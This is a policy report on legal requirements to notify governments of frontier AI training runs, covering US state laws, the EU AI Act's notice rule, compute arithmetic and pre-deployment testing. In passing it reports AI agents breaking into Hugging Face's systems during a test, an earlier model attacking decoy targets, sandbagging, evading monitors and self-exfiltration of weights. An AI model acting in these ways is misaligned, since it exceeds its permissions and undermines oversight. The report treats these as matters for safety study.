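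Two other duties could give the state earlier information. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model the public has not seen, though its main training would normally be over. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, could happen during training. The report would then reach the state in time to matter for that run, but only after the incident had occurred.

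New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and developers must register with the state from November 2026. The legislature redrafted the act to follow California's closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Registration is new and gives New York a list of developers with a contact at each, which solves a problem BIS had in 2024, when it had to identify the companies for its survey itself. However, the state does not learn from registration when a developer will next start a run.

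Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, which would need the same check before anyone could say that no state requires notice of a training run.

| Instrument | Trigger | Moment of disclosure | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 (never in force) | A run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter, so often before training | BIS |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A model that may pass the NSA's cyber threshold | During development if the developer chooses; access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal government |
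| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's signature | No notice of a planned run among the reported terms | External auditor and board committee |
| California's SB 53 | Training begun or completed, with more than 10^26 operations used or intended; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days; model report by release | Office of Emergency Services; the public for model reports |
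| New York's RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer | Registration from November 2026; incidents within 72 hours once the act is in force | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

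## What must developers tell the European Commission, and when?

The EU requires a kind of notice that the United States no longer requires. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a compute threshold, so the notice is usually due before training ends. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Notices go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models.

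The duty falls on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A provider can be based anywhere in the world.

### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission's web pages *Article 51* and *Article 52* give the current wording of the law, including the EU's amendments of July 2026. Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models with high-impact capabilities. A model has these if it is at least as capable as the "most advanced" ones. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer operations in the class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

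The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed would reach it in about three days. The Commission must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, but as of July 2026 it was still 10^25.

A model also has to be general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather doesn't qualify. A model trained only on DNA sequences probably doesn't either, though the 2023 US order had a special low threshold for such models.

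### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met".

*Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the reason for the second trigger. Training takes considerable planning, including setting aside computing resources in advance, so a company can know before training is complete that its model will cross the threshold. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines. It says providers should estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run starts, since the planning is done by then. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify the Commission. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total, because a change of plan could later take the model over the threshold.

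That does not guarantee notice before the run starts. Suppose a developer settles its plan and its estimate on 1 March and starts training on 3 March. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission, 12 days into the run. With the cluster described above, a run of 10^26 operations would be about 40 per cent complete by then. Article 52 does not require the developer to delay training, even to wait for a reply.

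A developer could also dispute when it "knew". The guidelines set a fairly low bar, treating a provider as knowing once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A company that had reserved tens of thousands of chips for a run would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will enforce its own reading until the court rules otherwise.

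The recital also says the notice is meant to let the AI Office anticipate that a model is coming to market, and to let the provider start talking to the office early. It stresses models that a developer plans to release openly, since the rules are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model. The recital does not mention deciding whether the training should go ahead.

### What the notice contains

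The provider has to show that the model meets the requirement or will meet it. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for two things in particular:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations

This is much less than a developer knows by that stage. The guidelines do not require developers to report the start date, the expected finish date, the cluster's location or its security. An official who receives this notice learns that a large model is coming, but may not learn when.

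The figure is also approximate. Providers may estimate it by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore mean a true figure anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. This margin hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 may in fact be over it.

Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They use the same platform for incident reports and safety documents. Using EU SEND avoids one of the problems American companies raised with BIS, which had planned to collect its reports by email.

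### How to add up the compute

The threshold applies to the cumulative total, so a developer cannot count only pretraining. The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers everything that directly updates the parameters, as well as the computation used to generate synthetic training data (text or other material that a model produces), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If it merges several models into one, as the Abu Dhabi group did with its five specialist models, it must count the training of each.

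Providers can leave out:

- evaluations and red-team tests, which measure the model without improving it
- experiments that helped only because the staff learned something from them
- the training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learns from, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning

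Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on the rule. For example, suppose a model has 300 billion parameters, all active on every token. The first number in each calculation is the number of operations per parameter per token.

| Phase | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 6 × 300 billion × 5 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text with a model of the same size | 2 × 300 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
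| Training on the best 200 billion of those tokens | 6 × 300 billion × 200 billion | 0.36 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning on 400 billion tokens | 10 × 300 billion × 400 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The whole programme exceeds 10^25, although pretraining alone does not. A developer that planned all four phases from the start should notify the Commission around the time pretraining begins. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only afterwards, its original estimate would have been just under 10^25, and the two-week deadline would run from the later decision. The Commission would then hear about the model when most of the training was over. Adding the phases together still makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by splitting up a run.

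### One notice can cover many releases

The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. In its answers to common questions, it says this gives companies legal certainty, because nobody has found a good way to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A product with a new name may therefore legally be an old model.

On this reading, a provider that has notified the Commission of a model does not have to notify it again when it puts the same model through another round of reinforcement learning, however large. It must keep its technical documentation up to date and continue assessing the risks. But a big increase in capability after pretraining does not by itself require another notice under Article 52, even though officials might want to know about that in advance more than anything else.

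The same reading gives some new releases more time to comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission accepts that this deadline could also apply to a model released now if it derives from an older pretraining run.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifying company must then send its own notice.

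### How a provider can contest the label

A provider can argue in its notice that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the provider must prove. The European Commission expects the provider to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that is relevant to capability, including the model's architecture, size and training data, and the tools it will use.

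A developer that accepts the label can send one number and an explanation, but one that says its model is harmless has to reveal far more. At the time of the notice, the Commission will therefore have the most information about the models that are probably least important.

The argument should also get easier to make for models near the threshold, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, and the Commission says it will consider how far above 10^25 operations a model is. If Grok 3 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, as xAI's cluster would have allowed, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 used a twenty-fifth as many. Its provider would still have to explain why any strong benchmark scores don't make it one of the most advanced models.

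Safeguards do not help the provider's case. The Commission considers that a model with good protections still poses the underlying risk, and that the provider should use those protections to meet its duties rather than to escape them. The duties continue while the provider contests the label. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end from the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

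### What the Commission can do after a notice

Since August 2025, the Commission has been able to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Its main enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information and documents.

If those are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office request access to the model, including source code, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft procedural rules that would extend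 inspection to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request a provider to:

- comply with its general duties, such as documentation
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

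The Commission can back up these powers with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also fine a provider that fails to send its notice, and can classify the model as posing systemic risk without that notice.

### Do these powers reach a run in progress?

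Lawyers can read the Act in two ways on whether its duties apply before a model is placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, says that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research and development before then. The Act's definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market supports this reading. On this strict reading, a company in the middle of its first training run has no model to report and no duties under the Act.

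The European Commission reads the law more broadly. It says the Act covers models placed on the market "including their development and use", and in its guidelines it counts a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run. Under the guidelines, companies should also give notice if they are training or planning a model "with a view to" selling it in the EU. This is the better reading, because the notice is meant to help officials anticipate a launch (Recital 112), and a notice due only after the launch could not do that.

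If the Commission is right, a large training run comes under regulation before it finishes. A run of 10^26 operations passes the EU threshold when a tenth of the computing is done. From then on, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents, including theft of the model's parameters or the model itself copying them out. The AI Office could presumably ask for documents or ask to test a checkpoint at that stage, since Article 92 does not limit evaluations to finished models.

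A power to halt the run is much harder to find. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern the market, and a half-trained model is not on the market. The Commission's best legal route would be to treat a pause in training as a "mitigation measure", which it could try because Article 93 does not define the term. But it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern. To get one, it would have to consult the board, request access, give the company time to provide it, and run the tests, and training could continue throughout. A company would also point out that the legislators named three market measures but not a halt to training.

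The Commission does have indirect influence, because a developer that expects to be shut out of the EU has less reason to spend money finishing the model. The developer might still finish it and sell it elsewhere, and a company that never intended to serve the EU market has little to lose. Keeping a model in-house is a less certain way to avoid the EU's rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models, so a company that builds such a model into its own working systems may count as having placed it on the market.

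### What has happened since August 2025

The first notices were due by 16 August 2025, from companies that on 2 August were training, or planning to train, a covered model for the EU market. For the following year, the Commission could not fine companies that failed to notify it. It encouraged companies to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training, partly so that they could launch their models on time.

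Shortly before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission published a brief account of that first year. The AI Office had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies had signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission said it would continue the dialogues after August 2026 and use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

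The account gives no number of notices and names no models. It also does not mention the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secrets, though a list may still exist. More important for advance notice, the account gives no dates, so it cannot show whether any company notified the Commission before a run began, during it or after it. The Commission wrote the account before 2 August 2026, so it also cannot show whether officials have since made binding requests for information or whether a developer has disputed when its two weeks began.

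## Would a notice arrive early enough?

Neither BIS nor the Commission has published the date of any notice it received, so the only way to judge whether a notice would leave officials enough time is to compare the rules with the length of real training runs.

### How long the computing takes

A cluster at the reporting threshold in the 2023 order, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster ten times larger would finish the same run in about 3 days. A run five times larger would take the original cluster about 145 days.

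| Size of run | Cluster at the 2023 threshold (10^20 a second) | Cluster ten times larger (10^21 a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 145 days | 14.5 days |

The 40 per cent figure is cautious. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a paper on data centres in orbit, puts the share achieved in frontier training at 40 to 70 per cent. The 29 days would fall to 17 at 70 per cent and rise to 58 at 20 per cent, the low end of the range in the 2025 study for the Commission.

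Clusters ten times as fast as the threshold are close to being built. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* mentions plans to bring 400,000 online for what follows Astra. These chips are a newer generation than the H100. If each is two and a half times as fast, 400,000 of them have a combined top speed of 10^21 operations a second and could carry out a run of 10^26 operations in three days.

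### How long real runs last

So far, developers have mostly used bigger clusters to train bigger models, not to finish sooner. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and data centres, gives training times for six models trained with more than 10^25 operations. All six took about three months, although the largest used about 32 times as much compute as the smallest. The last column of the table below assumes a steady pace.

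| Model | Published | Operations | Days of training | Day on which it passed 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 | 95 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 23 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 3 |

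The Grok 3 figures imply that xAI's 100,000 H100s ran at 45 per cent of their top speed. That fits the 40 per cent assumption, though Epoch may have calculated its total in a similar way.

Evidence from 2026 is more limited. Elon Musk claimed that pretraining xAI's largest model, with 10 trillion parameters, takes about two months, according to a personal blog (alby13, 2026). The source is weak, but the figure is in the usual range.

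Training runs may get longer, which would give officials more time. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because the developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. But training time didn't grow between 2023 and early 2025 for the six models in the table, and Epoch accepts that developers could add chips instead of training for longer. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher used a slower trend and projected nine-month runs only by the end of the decade. Three months is therefore a safer basis for a notice rule than nine.

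Even that is too long for some runs the rule would cover. A company whose cluster performs 10^21 operations a second could train a secondary model above the 10^26-operation threshold in a few days, between two flagship runs.

### What the quarterly calendar would have caught

The rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would require companies to send a notice every quarter covering their plans for the next six months. Suppose a company with a cluster at the threshold decides on 20 April to carry out a run of 10^26 operations. The run starts on 1 May and finishes around 30 May. The company has already sent its April notice, and the next is due on 15 July, about 46 days after the run ends. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August.

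The company might even have argued that it could leave out a finished run. The operative text published in the Federal Register requires companies to identify activities planned for the six months after the notice. Only the explanation before that text clearly extends the report to activities that occurred during the quarter. Arnold & Porter told clients in *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) that they would have to report both planned and past activities, which is surely what BIS meant.

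A company that reports a run in advance can also finish it before officials know much about it. Say it sends its notice on 15 April, starts the next day and finishes around 15 May. If BIS takes a week to write its questions, the answers are due on 22 May. On a cluster ten times larger, the same run would finish by 19 April, probably before BIS has asked anything.

A three-month run is less likely to be missed entirely, but the notice still comes late. If the run starts on 1 May, the July notice arrives on day 75 of 90, and the answers are due two weeks after the run ends. A 145-day run that started the same day would be about half complete when the notice arrived.

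A late notice can still help officials test a model before its release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, so officials who learned of the May run in July might have time to prepare tests. But the company could already be using the model internally.

BIS gets much more warning when a company plans well ahead. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to start a three-month run on 1 September. The run falls within the six months covered by the April notice, so BIS learns of it 139 days before it starts. Even if BIS takes a month to send questions and the company takes the full 30 days to reply, the answers arrive on 14 June, 79 days before the run starts.

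The weak point of the design is therefore the gap between notices, which can be as long as 92 days. A plan settled at least 92 days before the run starts is certain to appear in a notice before then. A plan settled 11 days ahead, at a random point in the quarter, has about one chance in eight of appearing in one. To guarantee officials 60 days' notice, the company would have to settle its plan 152 days ahead. Lengthening the look-ahead from six months to a year would not give officials earlier notice of a plan made in April and carried out in May.

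### How far ahead developers plan

Developers have to plan a new cluster months or years ahead. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest take under two years. Even the fastest builds take longer than a minimum run. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk as saying that xAI completed Colossus, the cluster it built to train Grok, in 122 days. Quartz (2026) reports a 12-month target for the successor, Colossus 2, to reach a gigawatt of power.

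Companies arrange chips early too. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported that Nvidia had allocated xAI enough chips to train large models on Colossus 2 in early 2026, though xAI still had to raise the money to pay for them. Epoch AI assumes that a site takes another 150 days to start operating after the roof is on, because the company has to fit out the building, install the racks and connect the network.

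But officials who know when a cluster will be ready may still not know when each run on it will start. OpenAI already trains frontier models at its site in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater site. The next run at either site needs no new building, so it can be planned much closer to its start. alby13 reports that xAI was training seven models at once on Colossus 2 in April 2026. The public evidence on lead times is mostly about construction, and it is strongest for the first big run at a new site.

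### When the EU's two weeks run out

The EU's deadline depends on when the developer knows that its model will cross 10^25 operations. Take a three-month run that starts on 1 September on a cluster at the American threshold, and will use about 3 × 10^26 operations. The notice could be due on quite different dates:

- If the company knows on 1 June, when it reserves the cluster, the notice is due by 15 June, 78 days before the start.
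- If it knows on 28 August, when its engineers finish the compute estimate, the notice is due by 11 September, ten days into the run.
- If it knows only when the total passes 10^25, on 3 September, the notice is due by 17 September, when the run is about a fifth complete.

The June date best fits the Commission's view that a company knows it will cross the threshold once it can reasonably foresee doing so. The threshold is only about 3 per cent of the planned total, so the company could foresee crossing it without a settled plan. Even if it cut the run by nine-tenths, it would still be well over the threshold.

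Growth in compute also makes the least favourable reading less harmful for flagship models, because larger runs pass the threshold earlier in training. At a steady pace, GPT-4 would have passed 10^25 FLOP on day 45 of its 95-day run, so a notice two weeks later would have arrived on day 59. For Grok 3, the notice would have arrived on day 17 of a 90-day run.

Under the EU's rule, a company with a cluster ten times larger could still complete almost all of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in the two weeks before the notice is due, if it started on the day it made its decision. But for the run decided on 20 April, the notice would be due on 4 May, three days after the start and 72 days earlier than under BIS's quarterly calendar.

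### Choosing a schedule

A government could also tie the notice to the start of the run. The table shows how three schedules would apply to the 29-day run decided on 20 April to start on 1 May, and to the three-month run decided on 1 March to start on 1 September.

| Schedule | Run planned for 1 May | Run planned for 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notice with a six-month look-ahead | Due 15 July, 46 days after the run ends | Due 15 April, 139 days before the start |
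| Notice within 14 days of the decision | Due 4 May, three days into the run | Due 15 March, 170 days before the start |
| Notice at least 60 days before the start | Filed 20 April; the run cannot start until 19 June | Due by 3 July, 60 days before the start |

Only a notice due a fixed number of days before training starts guarantees officials any time to consider a run planned at short notice. It works as a waiting period, which in this case delays the developer by 49 days. A notice due when the developer decides to train avoids that delay, but the developer can put off the notice by calling its plan provisional until the last moment. The rule would need a trigger that leaves a record, such as approving the budget or reserving the chips. Quarterly reports are easier to administer and show officials the whole industry, so they work better as a supplement to a notice for each run than as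 a replacement for it.

Whichever schedule a government chooses, the first notice can quickly become out of date. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In August, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it carried out smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the BIS calendar, the company would have reported its plans on 15 July and not again until 15 October, seven weeks after the restart. A duty to report a pause, a restart or a large change in compute within a week would have kept officials up to date.

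Between those dates, OpenAI did voluntarily tell the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So a company can report a change promptly when it wants to, although this change was to a release rather than a training run.

The main federal bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would not fill the gap. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would require reports on releases, incidents and risks from existing models, but no notice before training. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a large developer newly covered by the law at least 90 days to publish its safety framework. A typical frontier run could start and finish in that time.

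### Would fixed dates slow research?

Developers can object that their plans change from week to week, and that a fixed date would either delay the work or make them report runs that never happen. OpenAI's plans did change over the summer, and Research & Development World reports that xAI missed its planned end-of-2025 launch for Grok 5.

Waiting can also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of computing hardware at about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. If a company writes off the hardware in a one-gigawatt cluster over four years, leaving it idle would waste about $20 million a day, or about $1 billion over 49 days.

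Belfield replies that frontier runs are long and expensive, that companies plan and check them extensively before starting, and that only a few companies carry them out, once or twice a year. Telling the government what they have already worked out would add little work. While it waits, a company can use the cluster for smaller runs or to serve customers. For a new cluster, the notice period can overlap with construction. Even though xAI built Colossus in only 122 days, it could have filed a 60-day notice on day 62 and started training as soon as the machines were ready.

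This reply is convincing for flagship models, but "once or twice a year" already looks out of date if xAI trains seven models at once. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have used more than 10^26 operations by 2030. A 60-day wait for each would delay a lot of ordinary work and overwhelm officials with notices. It would make more sense to require the wait only for runs near the largest to date, and to accept a notice at the time of the decision for the rest.

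A notice can also leave room for plans to change. The developer could give a range of start dates, a maximum amount of compute and the cluster it expects to use. It could then change the training data or postpone the start by a week without filing again, but it would have to file a new notice to double the compute or start before the earliest date.

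## Could anyone tell, before or during a run, that it should be stopped?

Officials who hear about a run in time still need a reason to object to it. Forecasts made before training are least reliable for the specific dangerous abilities that matter most, and tests during training give better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training in 2026, so their reasons for stopping can also be examined.

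### What a developer can forecast

The most reliable forecasts are of training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly according to a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. To find E, A and b, a developer trains a series of small models, fits the curve to their losses and extends it to the size of the planned run. For example, if b is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above E.

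The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and it was accurate.

An ability can change much more abruptly than the loss. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 87 attempts. At 90 per cent it succeeds about one time in eight, and at 99 per cent about four times in five. A developer that gave the weakest of these models 50 attempts would more often than not see no successes, and might wrongly conclude that the ability was a long way off.

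OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but the company said other abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how scores for individual tasks change with scale. It found a predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time, and small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Dangerous abilities are probably harder to forecast than the ordinary tasks in that study, because small models may not show them at all.

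*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as an example of a sudden change. In-context learning emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. The compute used to train leading models grows by about that much every year, so a similar change could occur between one flagship model and the next.

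OpenAI now wants safety rules to use a measure based on loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss, alongside other tests. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

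A developer could forecast perplexity before a run and put it in the notice. This would be more informative than compute alone, because perplexity also reflects better algorithms and data. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, its total loss is 1,500. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 750 longer tokens has the same total loss, so its average loss is 2. The first model's perplexity is 4.5 and the second's is 7.4.

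Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Once a run is under way, the developer can test a checkpoint by setting it tasks related to a danger such as cyberattacks. The developer first gives the checkpoint some extra training in following instructions and using tools, because a raw checkpoint may fail tasks that the finished model will do easily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that companies' policies provided for tests during training and set conditions for halting development.

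According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first safety policy, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute (which also counts gains from better algorithms) doubled. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, a doubling schedule could put tests on days 11, 23, 45 and 90. Half the computing happens between the last two tests, and the final result arrives after training has ended, too late to stop the run. More frequent tests would help, but unless the developer pauses training for each round, the results will describe an earlier version of the model.

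OpenAI took several weeks to determine what its Astra model could do. On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 per cent on one existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen related material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

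This creates a problem for any rule that depends on test results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. But the company can confirm that a model has reached this level only by testing it, and by then some training has already happened without those safeguards, unless the company applied them as a precaution.

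Tests can also miss failures that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited access.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation that month. OpenAI then created another test, which gave models very hard tasks along with decoy targets they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. If OpenAI had run this test before the incident, a result like GPT-5.6 Sol's would have been a strong reason for caution.

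Astra's perfect record on the decoys is reassuring only if the model did not realise it was being tested. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, among the risks it is still learning to measure.

Testing has its own risks, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A government that required more tests of unfinished models would also have to make sure developers ran those tests somewhere secure.

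### Making the case for a run

The structured argument Belfield wants developers to submit for their runs is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term for arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context, and note its history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to development, including training and fine-tuning.

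The two main arguments a developer can make for a training run are that the model will be too weak to cause serious harm, and that the developer's safeguards will hold even if the model is capable and misbehaves. The first argument depends on forecasts, which are unreliable for dangerous abilities. The second depends largely on things an inspector could examine before training starts, such as the isolated computing environment, the monitoring software and the people on call.

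OpenAI relies mostly on the second argument in its own guidelines. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Three accounts describe the conditions in more detail: The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The main ones are:

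- **Training data and rewards.** People and AI agents review the training data, and the scoring system penalises models that cheat. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.
- **Tests of behaviour.** The developer checks whether the model behaves as intended, including under stress. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets a level at which this would block the run.
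- **Containment.** The developer uses checkpoints from the run to attack its own isolated environments and find gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system watches what the agents do and stores the record where nobody can alter it.
- **Approval.** Several senior managers review the case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.
- **Stopping.** If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

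OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate data for another model, so that they can undo the effects.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them and still begin a huge pretraining run without a safety case. This is a serious gap, because a notice given before a run would mainly describe pretraining. OpenAI also calls safety cases a goal it is working towards, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

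Thezvi thinks full compliance would be a great improvement but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if it failed, and would ideally give the board and technical staff vetoes too. He is wary of safety arguments that work through a list of risks, because they can miss risks the list leaves out.

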